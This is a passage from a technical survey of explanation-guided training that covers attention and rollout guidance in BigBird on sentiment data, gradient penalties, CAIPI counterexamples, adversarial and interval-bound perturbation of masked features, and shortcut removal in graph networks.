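Here $A^l$ contains the attention weights of layer $l$, and the identity matrix $I$ accounts for the vector each position carries to the next layer. In the example, the position of "moving" consists of 0.55 "moving" and 0.45 "French" after the first layer. The summary token combines half of that mixture with half of its own vector, so rollout assigns 0.275 to "moving" and 0.225 to "French".

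A loss that compares top-layer attention with the highlights is zero for this model. A loss on rollout is above zero, and training would lower it partly by reducing the 0.9 in the first layer. Input times gradient is also a global method, because the gradient runs from the output back through every layer to the words.

Ferreira and colleagues trained BigBird on 6,920 SST sentences, guiding it with each of these three methods separately. They used the same loss as in the table above, with $\lambda = 1$, and 15 random seeds. To check the models, they also computed two global attributions that take too much time or memory to use in a training loss. ALTI resembles rollout but measures how much each position contributes to the resulting vector, instead of relying on the attention weights alone. DecompX splits every vector into one part for each input word and follows the parts through all the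 layers, either stopping at the final classifier or continuing through it. In deletion tests on the unguided model, ALTI and the two versions of DecompX were the most faithful methods.

### A change in the last layer only

The next table shows how plausible the attributions were on held-out SST sentences. The numbers are AUCs in per cent for ranking highlighted words above the others, so 50 is chance.

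| Training | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Input times gradient | ALTI | DecompX with classifier | DecompX without classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 57.5 |
| Guided top-layer attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 58.4 | 57.8 |
| Guided rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 58.6 | 57.4 |
| Guided input times gradient | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 58.0 | 57.6 |

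Without guidance, top-layer attention gave more weight to words that people had not highlighted. Stacey and colleagues saw something similar in BERT, whose attention often went to full stops and to words such as "a" and "is". Guidance raised the plausibility of top-layer attention from 35.6 to 78.6, but plausibility stayed about the same for DecompX with the classifier (58.5 before and 58.4 after), rollout, and input times gradient. Anyone who looked only at top-layer attention would have concluded that the model had learned to use the highlighted words.

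ALTI rose from 59.0 to 64.5. Some of this increase is probably a direct effect of the explanation loss, since ALTI uses the last layer's attention weights. When Ferreira and colleagues trained a model on the explanation loss alone, with no sentiment labels, ALTI rose to 78.2 while DecompX with the classifier fell to 52.0. A higher ALTI score is therefore weak evidence that the model's decisions depend more on the highlighted words.

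The same pattern appeared when they computed plausibility separately for each layer. Guiding top-layer attention made the last layer more plausible but changed the plausibility of the lower layers little. They also compared how the guided and unguided models rank the words of a sentence. For every method except top-layer attention, the two rankings were about as similar as those of two unguided models with different seeds.

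The guided model's attention also matched highlights better on reviews from other sources, with an AUC of 69.7 instead of 51.9 on 50 Yelp reviews. Input times gradient again showed no improvement (50.7 and 51.5).

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the model can reduce the explanation loss in the last layer while lower layers keep using other words, as in the example of the French drama. This can happen without any change in the lower layers. If most positions already contain information about the whole sentence by the last layer, training can shift weight between them with little effect on the decision. Friedrich and colleagues had found a similar gap in image models, where guidance through Grad-CAM improved Grad-CAM explanations much more than LIME explanations. Other researchers have also shown that a model's explanations can change without a matching change in its behaviour.

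Guiding rollout or input times gradient hardly changed even the guided attribution. For rollout, the explanation loss ended at 0.064, twice the 0.032 that training on this loss alone could reach. At $\lambda = 1$, the classification loss evidently outweighed the explanation loss.

### Accuracy over 15 runs

The accuracy gain that Joshi and colleagues reported persisted with more runs but was much smaller. The numbers below are F1 scores in per cent, averaged over the positive and negative classes, with standard deviations. IMDB contains film reviews, and the Amazon reviews here are of films and television.

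| Training | SST test | Movies | Yelp | IMDB | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 94.4 ± 0.5 | 91.0 ± 4.4 | 94.4 ± 1.0 | 91.2 ± 1.6 | 83.9 ± 0.9 |
| Guided top-layer attention | 94.3 ± 0.7 | 93.1 ± 2.4 | 95.1 ± 0.4 | 91.9 ± 1.1 | 84.1 ± 0.6 |
| Guided rollout | 94.1 ± 0.8 | 92.7 ± 2.7 | 94.8 ± 0.7 | 91.9 ± 1.0 | 84.2 ± 0.5 |
| Guided input times gradient | 94.1 ± 0.6 | 91.1 ± 3.4 | 94.7 ± 0.5 | 91.3 ± 1.4 | 84.3 ± 0.9 |

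Guided attention gained 2.1 points on Movies, compared with 6.3 over three runs in the earlier study. By a t-test on these means and spreads, only its gain of 0.7 points on Yelp is significant at the usual 5% level. Ferreira and colleagues point out that a few poor runs exaggerate the average differences, and suggest that guidance helps partly by making such runs rarer. The smaller spread on Movies, 2.4 instead of 4.4, is consistent with this.

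A better match with the highlights is unlikely to have caused the gain, and the row for rollout is perhaps the best evidence. Averaged over the four datasets from new sources, guided rollout gained 0.8 points, nearly as much as guided attention's 0.9, even though it left every attribution almost unchanged, including rollout itself.

Neither a model's F1 on SST nor the plausibility of its attributions there predicted its F1 on Movies. Plausibility on Movies and Yelp did not predict F1 on those datasets either. Ying and colleagues also found earlier that plausibility and accuracy had almost no correlation across their question-answering models.

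### Forcing the explanation loss close to its minimum

These results leave open what would happen if a model really did match the highlights throughout. To find out, Ferreira and colleagues turned the explanation loss into a constraint:

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{task}}(\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad L_{\text{expl}}(\theta) \le b$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's weights. To choose the bound $b$, they first trained models on the explanation loss alone and noted how low it went. In the constrained version, training adjusts the coefficient on the explanation loss, raising it while that loss exceeds $b$. They kept only models whose explanation loss on held-out sentences was within 10% of the bound. For rollout, this brought the loss down to 0.033, close to the minimum of 0.032.

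| Training | DecompX without classifier (AUC) | SST test | Movies | Yelp | IMDB | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 57.5 | 94.4 ± 0.5 | 91.0 ± 4.4 | 94.4 ± 1.0 | 91.2 ± 1.6 | 83.9 ± 0.9 |
| Constrained top-layer attention | 56.8 | 94.5 ± 0.5 | 90.6 ± 4.8 | 94.5 ± 1.3 | 90.7 ± 2.2 | 83.4 ± 1.1 |
| Constrained rollout | 81.3 | 91.1 ± 0.8 | 89.6 ± 2.7 | 92.4 ± 0.8 | 89.2 ± 0.9 | 81.4 ± 0.8 |
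| Constrained input times gradient | 64.8 | 91.6 ± 1.5 | 75.8 ± 15.1 | 89.0 ± 6.2 | 83.4 ± 7.6 | 80.0 ± 2.6 |

Applying the constraint to top-layer attention raised the plausibility of the guided attribution to 87.6, but the plausibility of the DecompX attributions still did not change. The accuracy gain on new sources also disappeared. According to the paper's summary, this version is more accurate on new data, but in the detailed results its F1 score is lower than the unguided model's on three of the four datasets.

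Constraining rollout, by contrast, raised its own plausibility from 27.9 to 89.1 and made all the other attributions more plausible too. DecompX rose from 57.5 to 81.3 without the classifier and from 58.5 to 76.9 with it, and the change extended through all the layers. On the 50 Yelp reviews, DecompX without the classifier rose from 60.3 to 67.9. This is good evidence that the model had come to depend more on the highlighted words, but the model was also less accurate on every dataset. Constraining input times gradient also affected the other attributions, though less strongly, and accuracy fell further. Training was unstable, and only about one run in three lowered both losses.

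Ferreira and colleagues also varied $\lambda$ between 0 and 100 instead of imposing a bound. As the explanation loss fell, the classification loss rose, more so with rollout than with top-layer attention. We would expect this if top-layer attention can match the highlights without much change to the rest of the model.

With constrained rollout, F1 fell by 3.3 points on SST itself and by an average of 2.0 points on the other four datasets. The constraint made the model worse at classifying sentiment in general, and the drop was somewhat smaller on unfamiliar reviews, so the lower accuracy doesn't show that relying on the highlighted words particularly hurts a model on new sources.

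The form of the target may be part of the reason. It divides the attribution equally among the highlighted words and gives none to the others. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) reports that the highlights in SST cover 46% of the words on average. A model that has to weight all of those words equally can't give "superb" more weight than a minor word in the same phrase. Joshi and colleagues similarly note that highlighted words are unlikely to be equally important. A looser target, or a bound somewhere between the two versions, might do better. Ferreira and colleagues ask how much extra plausibility is desirable.

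### How far the result extends

For sentiment analysis with BigBird, the gain on new sources did not come from greater reliance on the highlighted words, since it appeared when that reliance had not measurably increased and was absent when reliance had clearly increased. A general side effect of the extra loss better explains the gain, although Ferreira and colleagues did not test this with random highlights.

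Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, did run that control. They guided the attention of BERT and a related model, DeBERTa, towards either human-highlighted words or the same number of random words, chosen where possible from those nobody had highlighted. The tasks were sentiment analysis, hate speech detection and judging whether a text is for or against something. Random words often improved performance about as much as human highlights. In a separate test, they shuffled the training labels so that a model could only memorise them. Unguided models began to overfit sooner than models guided by either human or random highlights. This supports the idea that the extra loss helps mainly by reducing overfitting.

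Highlights can still help. In the inference task of Stacey and colleagues, shuffling the explanations removed the gain. Attention also changed in the second-to-last layer, which they had not guided. There, the premise and the token after it received 31.1% of the summary token's attention in the unguided model and 54.2% in the guided one. This would make sense if the guided model relied less on the hypothesis alone, which is the known shortcut. But a general shift towards the premise cannot fully explain the gain, because the shuffled targets assigned just as much attention to the premise as the real ones. These figures are also attention weights, and Stacey and colleagues did not check them with a method like DecompX.

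Ferreira and colleagues think other tasks are unlikely to behave differently, but they tested only sentiment analysis and one pretrained model. Kamp and colleagues compared four small language models on six datasets and found that the effect of guided attention on accuracy varied with the task and the model. Guided attention helped BERT recognise arguments on topics absent from its training data.

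The highlights are another limitation. In SST, a heuristic derives them from people's sentiment ratings of individual phrases, not from words people marked to explain the labels. For the 50 Yelp reviews, a language model drafted the highlights and the researchers corrected them. The Movies reviews have human highlights, but the reviews are too long for ALTI and DecompX, the most faithful methods, so neither could be used as a check there.

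Ferreira and colleagues also use attributions to infer which words a model relies on. In deletion tests on the unguided model, DecompX was more faithful than top-layer attention, but they did not repeat these tests on the guided models. The sentiment datasets contain no known shortcut whose removal would show directly whether guidance had changed the models' decisions.

Herrewijnen and colleagues created such a shortcut in a set of 500 film reviews by changing the punctuation in up to three quarters of them, so that positive reviews had only exclamation marks and negative ones only question marks. They then tested the models on reviews in which the marks were swapped. When the shortcut was strong, guidance from human highlights reduced the models' sensitivity to it more than guidance from random words did. The random words never included the punctuation marks, so both kinds of guidance directed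 attention away from the shortcut. The human highlights probably worked better because of the words they directed attention towards.

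## Perturbing the features that a person marks as irrelevant

An irrelevance mask can also guide training without any attribution. The model trains on copies of the examples that have new content under the mask but keep the same label, so it makes mistakes during training if it relies on the masked features. Heo and colleagues developed the fullest version of this idea and tested it partly on photographs of plants in which other researchers had found an unintended shortcut.

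### Leaf discs on agar

In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons by interacting with their explanations*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) trained networks to recognise Cercospora leaf spot, a fungal disease, on small discs of sugar beet leaf. Each disc lay on agar, a jelly-like growth medium, and only about half of the infected discs had visible spots. The networks reached a balanced accuracy of 89% on ordinary colour images and 99% on hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracies on healthy and diseased leaves, so guessing gives 50%. The researchers were suspicious of such a high score on a difficult task, and heatmaps showed that the networks were using the agar around the leaf.

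They corrected the networks with a mask over the background and a version of the 2017 gradient penalty applied to the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Balanced accuracy fell to 95% on the hyperspectral images and to 87% on the colour images, where the networks still based some decisions on the background.

These test images still contained the agar, which gave an advantage to any network that used it. To remove that advantage, Schramowski and colleagues replaced the background of the hyperspectral test images with a constant value. When that value was the average of the background, the correction raised accuracy from 81% to 87%. When it was the average of the whole image, leaf included, the correction raised accuracy from 50% to 82%. The training images showed real agar, never a background partly the colour of a leaf, so some of the uncorrected network's fall to 50% may be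 due to the unfamiliar images.

### Counterexamples that keep the label

Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, had proposed a correction that needs no gradients and therefore works with any kind of model. Their method, CAIPI, is a loop between the model and a person:

1. The program selects an example, and the person sees the model's prediction and a LIME explanation of it.
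2. If the prediction is wrong, the person supplies the right label.
3. If the prediction is right but the explanation includes irrelevant parts, the person marks those parts.
4. For each marked part, the program adds $c$ copies of the example to the training data, with that part changed and the label kept. It then trains the model again.

The contrast documents of 2007 left out relevant phrases, and the classifier had to be less confident on them than on the originals, whereas CAIPI changes irrelevant parts and requires the same answer.

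The new content of a marked part can be random, a fixed alternative, or the same part of another example from the same class. The last option could easily fail, because copying a grey patch from one image to another changes nothing if all the images in the class have the same patch.

Teso and Kersting explain why the copies help with a linear support vector machine. It requires $y\,(w\cdot x + b) \ge 1$ for every training example, and only the examples for which the left side is exactly 1 determine the solution. Suppose that two copies $\bar x_1$ and $\bar x_2$ of the same example are both in this position. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

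$$w\cdot(\bar x_1 - \bar x_2) = 0$$

If the copies lie exactly on the margin and differ only in the irrelevant feature, with values of 0 and 3, then three times the feature's weight must be zero, so the classifier ignores the feature. Copies that are not exactly on the margin don't impose this condition, so the method only approximates it.

CAIPI was tested on a decoy version of Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. A network trained on labels alone scored 48.2% on the test images. Adding one counterexample per image, with the decoy pixels randomised, raised this to 82.1%, and adding five raised it to 85.8%. The 2017 gradient penalty gave 85.3%. A simulated user marked the decoys without mistakes, so these are results for perfect annotation.

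Friedrich and colleagues repeated the comparison over five runs. The last three columns of the table show their score for how much a model focuses on the wrong region in Decoy-MNIST, measured with three attribution methods. All numbers are percentages.

| Training | Decoy-MNIST accuracy | Decoy Fashion-MNIST accuracy | Wrong region: input gradient | Wrong region: Grad-CAM | Wrong region: LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
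| Labels only | 78.9 | 58.3 | 23.1 | 38.7 | 59.8 |
| Gradient penalty | 98.8 | 89.4 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 32.1 |
| Counterexamples | 98.9 | 87.7 | 7.3 | 14.7 | 36.9 |

Networks trained on images without decoys scored 98.8% and 89.1%, so both methods repaired nearly all the damage. The gradient penalty has a clear lead only on the attribution that it penalises, and the methods are close on the other two measures. The LIME scores of about a third probably include some importance assigned to the patch by mistake, because a network that does as well as one that never saw a decoy can hardly depend on the decoy that much.

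Counterexamples did much less on the photographs of skin lesions. The score for focus on the coloured patch went from 35.2% to 36.6% with Grad-CAM and from 63.6% to 61.5% with LIME, and accuracy fell from 88.4% to 87.5%. The Grad-CAM penalty described earlier had nearly halved the LIME score on the same photographs. Changing the inputs is therefore not always more effective than adding a penalty, at least as measured by attributions.

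### The worst noise under the mask

CAIPI's copies cover a few possible changes to the masked features. Heo and colleagues instead train against the most harmful change within a given range:

$$\ell(f(x), y) \;+\; \alpha \max_{|\epsilon_i|\le\kappa}\; \ell(f(x + \epsilon\odot m),\, y)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss $\ell$ on the unchanged example. In the second, $\epsilon$ is noise with each value between $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$, and multiplying it by the mask $m$ confines it to the irrelevant features. The maximum selects the noise that harms the prediction most, and $\alpha$ weights this term. If the second term is small, changing the irrelevant features by up to $\kappa$ cannot harm the prediction much.

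Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network in reasonable time, so Heo and colleagues try three approximations.

Avg-Ex draws random noise from a normal distribution several times and averages the losses. This is the simplest version, but the average loss can be low even if some particular noise would change the model's answer.

PGD-Ex searches for harmful noise by projected gradient descent, a standard method for attacking networks. It calculates how the loss depends on each masked pixel, moves the pixels a step in the direction that raises the loss, brings any out-of-range values back into the allowed range, and repeats. Heo and colleagues used seven steps. The search can miss the noise that raises the loss most and stop at a less harmful one.

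IBP-Ex uses interval bound propagation to compute an upper bound on the worst case. It replaces each masked pixel with the interval from $x_i - \kappa$ to $x_i + \kappa$ and works out, layer by layer, the interval in which each unit's output must lie. For example, if a unit computes $2x_1 - x_2$, with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2$ anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5, its output lies between 1.5 and 2.5. The loss then combines the lowest possible score for the correct class with the highest possible score for every other class.

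The intervals are safe but often too wide. Suppose two units both output $x_2$ and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic only bounds it between −1 and 1. Because this excess can build up from layer to layer, Heo and colleagues recommend the method for networks with fewer than four layers, although they also used it on larger ones.

On the skin photographs, training with the adversarial search took 4.9 times as long as ordinary training. Training with interval bounds took 2.2 times as long, and with the gradient penalty 2.3 times.

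### How large the noise has to be

The curve $g(x_2) = (3x_2 - x_2^3)/2$ has zero slope at $x_2 = 1$, so a gradient penalty there is zero even though the output depends on the shortcut. Noise can reveal this dependence, but only if it is large enough. With noise of up to 0.5, $x_2$ can take any value from 0.5 to 1.5. The output falls from 1 to 0.6875 at the lower end and 0.5625 at the upper end, so its sign, which determines the predicted class, stays the same. With noise of up to 2, $x_2$ can reach −1, where the output is −1 and the predicted class changes.

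The size of the noise also determines whether training favours $g$ over a model that ignores $x_2$. Suppose that $\alpha = 1$, the output is the score of a two-class model, and no other feature is available. The model that ignores $x_2$ always outputs 0 and has a loss of 0.69, so its two terms add up to 1.39. For $g$, with noise of up to 0.5, they add up to $0.31 + 0.45 = 0.76$, so training would still favour the shortcut. If the noise changes $x_2$ to −1, the second term for $g$ rises to 1.31 and the total to 1.63, which is worse than ignoring the shortcut.

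In this example, upward noise reverses the prediction sooner than downward noise, because $g$ crosses zero again at $x_2 = \sqrt 3$, or about 1.73. With noise of up to 2, the worst output is −9, at $x_2 = 3$. A real network may behave differently outside the range of its data, so it would be unwise to rely on this. Only the change from one class's shortcut value to the other's is certain to matter.

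Heo and colleagues varied the size of the noise on their own version of Decoy-MNIST, in which a coloured decoy fills half of each image. The table gives each network's accuracy on the digit it recognised worst, after training with the adversarial search but no gradient penalty. A network trained on labels alone scored 10.5%.

| Largest noise $\kappa$ | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
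| Worst-digit accuracy | 13.6% | 40.1% | 52.8% | 51.4% | 58.6% | 42.6% |

Weak noise hardly helped, as the example suggests. The exact peak is uncertain because the standard deviation at $\kappa = 4$ was 12.9 points over three runs. The drop at $\kappa = 5$ may mean that very strong noise makes training too hard.

### Two theorems about two features

Heo and colleagues also compare the two approaches mathematically, for a regression task with a relevant feature $x_1$ and a shortcut $x_2$. Their model is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that training narrows down to functions that fit the data. Each feature has a length scale $\theta_i$, the distance the feature has to move before the output is likely to change much, so a longer length scale gives a smoother function. The values of $1/\theta_i^2$ for both features come from the same gamma distribution with mean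 $a/b$, so a small $a/b$ means strong smoothing in both features.

Theorem 1 concerns an ideal gradient penalty, one that makes the slope with respect to $x_2$ exactly zero at every training example. It states that

$$f(x_1, x_2+\delta) - f(x_1,x_2) \;\ge\; \frac{2\delta a}{b}\;\Theta\!\left(x_1^2x_2^6 + \delta\, x_1^2x_2^5\right)$$

where $\delta$ is a shift in the shortcut and $\Theta$ means "of the order of". Even with all those slopes at zero, the output still changes with $x_2$ by an amount proportional to $a/b$. One can make the change small by making $a/b$ small, but this also smooths the response to the relevant feature.

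Theorem 2 concerns training on perturbed inputs and gives an upper limit instead:

$$|f(x_1, x_2+\delta) - f(x_1,x_2)| \;\le\; 2C\,\frac{a}{b}\,\delta_{\max}\, f_{\max}$$

Here $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest shift in $x_2$ considered, and $f_{\max}$ is the largest output. $C$ measures the gaps that training has left. It is the largest distance along $x_2$ from any possible input to the nearest input on which the model's loss is low. If the loss is low everywhere, $C$ is zero, and the output cannot depend appreciably on the shortcut, no matter how flexible the function is.

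Theorem 2 thus assumes that a perturbation method has achieved its goal, a low loss on inputs with a changed shortcut. Heavy smoothing is then unnecessary, but the theorem doesn't show that random noise or a seven-step search will achieve that goal. The proof of Theorem 1 also assumes that $\delta$ is much smaller than the distance to the training examples, so it doesn't cover every change that matters in practice.

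Both theorems apply only to Gaussian processes with two features. An appendix extends the argument to a two-layer network, where the sum of the squared weights times the size of the perturbation limits the change in output. Small weights are therefore enough to control the change, but an upper limit can't show that they are necessary. The three-layer example described earlier is better evidence for networks. Its class boundary curved with the irrelevant coordinate despite the gradient penalty. Strong weight decay straightened the boundary, but training with interval bounds made it nearly straight without any weight decay.

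### Many irrelevant features

Perturbation has a weakness of its own, which appears when the shortcut is spread over many features. Proposition 1 demonstrates it for random noise and a linear model. Each of $D$ irrelevant features equals the target $y$ exactly. The one relevant feature equals $y$ plus an error with variance $1/K$. Training adds independent noise with variance 1 to every irrelevant feature. The fitted weights are then

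$$w_{\text{irrelevant}} = \frac{1}{K+D}\ \text{ for each},\qquad w_{\text{relevant}} = \frac{K}{K+D}$$

With $K = 10$:

| Irrelevant features $D$ | Weight of the relevant feature | Total weight of the irrelevant features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

This happens because the noise in different irrelevant features is independent and mostly cancels out in their average. A single noisy irrelevant feature predicts $y$ much less accurately than the relevant one, with an error variance of 1 against 0.1, but the average of 1,000 of them has an error variance of only 0.001.

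Stronger noise would help, but the variance would have to rise from 1 to 1,000 to bring the relevant feature's weight back to 0.91 with 1,000 irrelevant features. Using the same random value for all the irrelevant features would also help, because their errors would no longer cancel, and the weight would be 0.91 for any $D$. This is an argument for recolouring a whole patch at once instead of adding separate noise to each pixel.

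A gradient penalty is another solution. In a linear model, the slope with respect to a feature is its weight, so the penalty is $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared irrelevant weights. Random noise adds a term of the same form to the average squared error, so the two methods are equivalent here, but $\lambda$ can be as large as necessary without distorting the inputs. With $D = 1{,}000$, a $\lambda$ of 999 restores the weight of 0.91.

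In a nonlinear network, the penalty and perturbation are no longer equivalent, but they complement each other. The penalty suppresses many small dependencies at the training examples, while perturbation detects dependencies that only appear further from those examples.

The results on Decoy-MNIST fit this account. The decoy here fills half of the image, whereas the grey patch of 2017 covered only 16 pixels. Heo and colleagues made the task harder because every method did well on an earlier version. The mask covers over a thousand values, and each one reveals the label.

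Worst-digit accuracy was 46.2% with the gradient penalty alone, 51.4% with the adversarial search alone, and 95.8% with both. It was 47.6% with interval bounds alone and 95.0% with interval bounds and the gradient penalty.

Both the adversarial search and the penalty were necessary. When Heo and colleagues kept the search but cut the penalty's weight from 1 to 0.0001, accuracy fell to 57.2%. When they kept the penalty but reduced the largest noise from 3 to 0.1, it fell to 30.0%. The method was fairly tolerant of settings between these extremes. For example, accuracy was 94.2% with a penalty weight of 0.1 and 91.3% with a largest noise of 1.

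With the penalty alone, the typical gradient on the decoy was only 0.0023, but this was still 26% of the gradient on the digit, so the network had become insensitive to both. With interval bounds alone, the gradient on the decoy was 6.7, but this was only 5% of the gradient on the digit. With the two combined, the gradient on the decoy was low both in absolute terms and relative to the gradient on the digit.

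The proposition explains the results of the adversarial search less exactly than those of random noise, which reached only 19.5% by itself. In the linear model, a perfect search would push all the irrelevant features in the same direction, so their effects would not cancel. Heo and colleagues think that the search and the interval bounds fall short because the worst case is hard to find or bound in so many dimensions.

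Heo and colleagues chose the settings for these scores using validation images in which the decoy was misleading, as it was in the test. Such images are often unavailable in practice. The score reported for the gradient penalty is uncertain, since none of the penalty strengths they list in an appendix gets above 36.2%. A different amount of weight decay may explain the discrepancy, and the combination scores far higher than either figure.

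Adding other explanation losses to the adversarial search helped much less. Worst-digit accuracy was 64.2% with CDEP and 62.1% with a penalty on integrated gradients. For a small vision transformer, a penalty on its attention maps raised the search's score only from 37.4% to 39.4%, which is within the variation between runs.

### Plants, skin lesions and ImageNet

The gains were smaller on photographs whose shortcuts nobody had added deliberately. The table gives worst-group accuracy (%) and its standard deviation over three runs. The plant groups are healthy and diseased leaves. The skin-lesion groups are cancerous lesions, harmless lesions with a coloured patch, and harmless lesions without one.

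| Training | Plants | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 54.8 ± 1.3 | 55.9 ± 2.3 |
| Gradient penalty | 68.2 ± 1.4 | 60.2 ± 7.4 |
| Random noise | 64.5 ± 0.3 | 55.2 ± 6.6 |
| Adversarial search | 78.5 ± 0.3 | 64.4 ± 4.3 |
| Interval bounds | 73.8 ± 1.7 | 64.2 ± 1.2 |
| Search and gradient penalty | 76.7 ± 2.8 | 67.5 ± 1.1 |
| Bounds and gradient penalty | 80.1 ± 0.3 | 65.2 ± 1.8 |

For the plants, the adversarial search and interval bounds both beat the gradient penalty, while random noise did slightly worse than the penalty. Adding the penalty to interval bounds raised their score by 6.3 points, but adding it to the search brought no improvement. Heo and colleagues had no photographs from outside the laboratory, so they replaced the background of the test images with the average colour of all the training images. This test favours perturbation, because models trained on altered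 backgrounds had already been trained on similar images. Schramowski and colleagues had also found the larger of their two gains with this kind of replacement.

In a second plant test, Heo and colleagues added noise to the background. With mild noise, worst-group accuracy was nearly the same for the gradient penalty alone (66.1%) and the penalty with adversarial search (67.2%). With the strongest noise, it was 34.8% for the penalty alone and 50.8% with the search. Again, the search uses background noise in training, and neither test shows how the models would do on leaves in a field.

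The skin-lesion results look less encouraging for the separate groups than they do by worst-group accuracy. Only the first two columns below cover images without a patch, where the network has to base its prediction on the lesion itself.

| Training | Harmless, no patch | Cancerous | Harmless, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 55.9 | 79.6 | 96.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 67.1 | 63.2 | 99.0 |
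| Adversarial search | 65.4 | 71.7 | 99.0 |
| Search and gradient penalty | 69.6 | 70.4 | 98.8 |

The combined method recognised more of the harmless lesions without a patch but missed about 30% of cancers instead of 20%. The average of the first two columns rose only from 67.8% to 70.0%, a small change given the variation between runs. Most of the gain in worst-group accuracy therefore came from calling more lesions harmless, with little improvement in telling the two kinds apart. This shift is expected when a network stops treating the absence of a patch as a sign of cancer, but the additional missed cancers would be a drawback in a clinic.

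A direct test suggests that some reliance on the patch remained. Heo and colleagues painted over the patches in harmless images with the image's average colour. Accuracy fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for networks trained with the adversarial search, and from 98.5% to 81.6% for those trained with interval bounds. Standard deviations between runs were about 17 points, and there is no figure for a network trained only on labels. The search may have missed the removal of a whole patch because it is a large, coordinated change. Interval bounds may have done better because they cover every combination of pixel values within the range.

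Salient-ImageNet is a set of everyday photographs with masks for the relevant and irrelevant regions. Its creators produced the masks from the activity of a network's units, and people then checked them. Heo and colleagues used about 600 images from six classes, such as gorillas and dragonflies, and a pretrained 18-layer network. They report relative core sensitivity (RCS), which compares the accuracy $A_{\text{irr}}$ when noise covers the irrelevant region with the accuracy $A_{\text{rel}}$ when it covers the relevant one:

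$$\text{RCS} = 100\times\frac{A_{\text{irr}} - A_{\text{rel}}}{2\min(\bar A,\, 1-\bar A)}, \qquad \bar A = \frac{A_{\text{irr}}+A_{\text{rel}}}{2}$$

The denominator is the largest difference possible at that average accuracy, so the best score is 100. RCS was 47.9 for training on labels, 52.5 for the gradient penalty, 58.7 for the adversarial search and 65.0 for the penalty and search combined. Ordinary accuracy fell from 96.4% to 88.3% with the gradient penalty but only to 94.6% with the combination, which is consistent with the theory that the penalty alone smooths too much. RCS measures how well a network withstands noise, so it again suits methods that train on noise. None of these experiments included a control with misplaced masks.

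### Perturbed inputs that leave the data distribution

Large changes to the input can produce examples unlike any the model will be used on, and training on those may harm its performance on real ones. For instance, the pneumonia networks that Viviano and colleagues trained only on shuffled images did no better than chance on intact X-rays. The theorems of Heo and colleagues don't account for this risk, but their method reduces it by keeping the unchanged example in the loss.

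In *PAC Learnability under Explanation-Preserving Graph Perturbations*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) study the problem for graphs, which are networks of nodes and edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. The explanation of a label is a part of the graph, such as a ring of atoms. One can create a new training example by adding or removing edges elsewhere and keeping the label.

They first show how valuable an explanation can be, using an example in which every graph consists of a large ring of any size plus either a triangle, for class 0, or a square, for class 1. A learner that may choose any rule could memorise each graph, and no finite number of labelled examples would guarantee that it does well on new ones. If it also knows that the triangle or square is the reason for the label, one example of each class is enough.

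Their second example shows how perturbation can go wrong. Graphs in class 0 have $n$ edges and contain a ring. Graphs in class 1 have $n+1$ edges and contain a star, which is one node joined to several others. The learner can only count edges, but it can learn to separate the classes perfectly from one example of each. Adding an edge to a class 0 graph, away from the ring, and keeping the label produces a graph in class 0 with $n+1$ edges, which contradicts the edge-count rule. Zheng and colleagues conclude that with such additions no finite amount of data is enough.

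The example is less worrying than it sounds for someone who wants to remove shortcuts. The ring and the star are the reasons for the labels, so the number of edges is a shortcut, and the perturbation makes it unreliable, as intended. Accuracy falls because the learner cannot detect rings or stars and because the shortcut still works in the test data. A more capable model could use the ring and the star instead. The example does show that perturbation can reduce accuracy as long as the old correlations hold, and that it can't help a model that has no better rule available.

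In experiments on artificial graphs, researchers made altered copies by removing a few edges outside the explanation, keeping the copies similar to the original data. With only four training graphs, a standard graph network then exceeded 90% accuracy, compared with about 75% without the copies. Doubling the number of edges instead usually gave no benefit. On a set of molecules, removing 30% of the edges outside the explanation lowered the accuracy of one type of network. The test graphs came from the same source as the training graphs, so these results concern how much data is needed, not whether networks rely on shortcuts.

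A change can be large and still produce realistic values, so this advice is compatible with the example of $g$, where small changes left the shortcut intact. Giving $x_2$ its value from the other class turns 1 into −1, which reverses the output of $g$ without leaving the range of the data. For a decoy patch, the equivalent change is to use the shade that belongs to a different digit. Such changes are harder to make to the background of a leaf or the edges of a molecule, because nobody has a list of realistic alternatives.

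Younesian, Azzolin and colleagues (2026) avoid altered graphs in *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance*. Their method, XIGL, returns to a gradient penalty but divides it by the total:

$$\lambda\,\frac{\sum_j m_j s_j^2}{\sum_j s_j^2}$$

Here $s_j$ is the gradient for node $j$, and $m_j$ is 1 if the node is irrelevant. Shrinking all the gradients by the same factor leaves the ratio unchanged, so uniform smoothing can't reduce this loss. The loss still depends on the slope only at the training examples, so it wouldn't penalise a response like $g$.

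They tested it on random graphs in which a coloured node revealed the class during training but was absent from the test graphs. Across four types of graph network, average accuracy rose from 51–60% to 71–74%, where guessing gives 50%. The standard deviations over five runs were around 20 points, which suggests the method worked well in some runs and failed in others. On a version of MNIST that turns digits into graphs, three of the four types improved, one of them from 0.2% to 33.4%, but the fourth fell from 31.5% to 30.7%.

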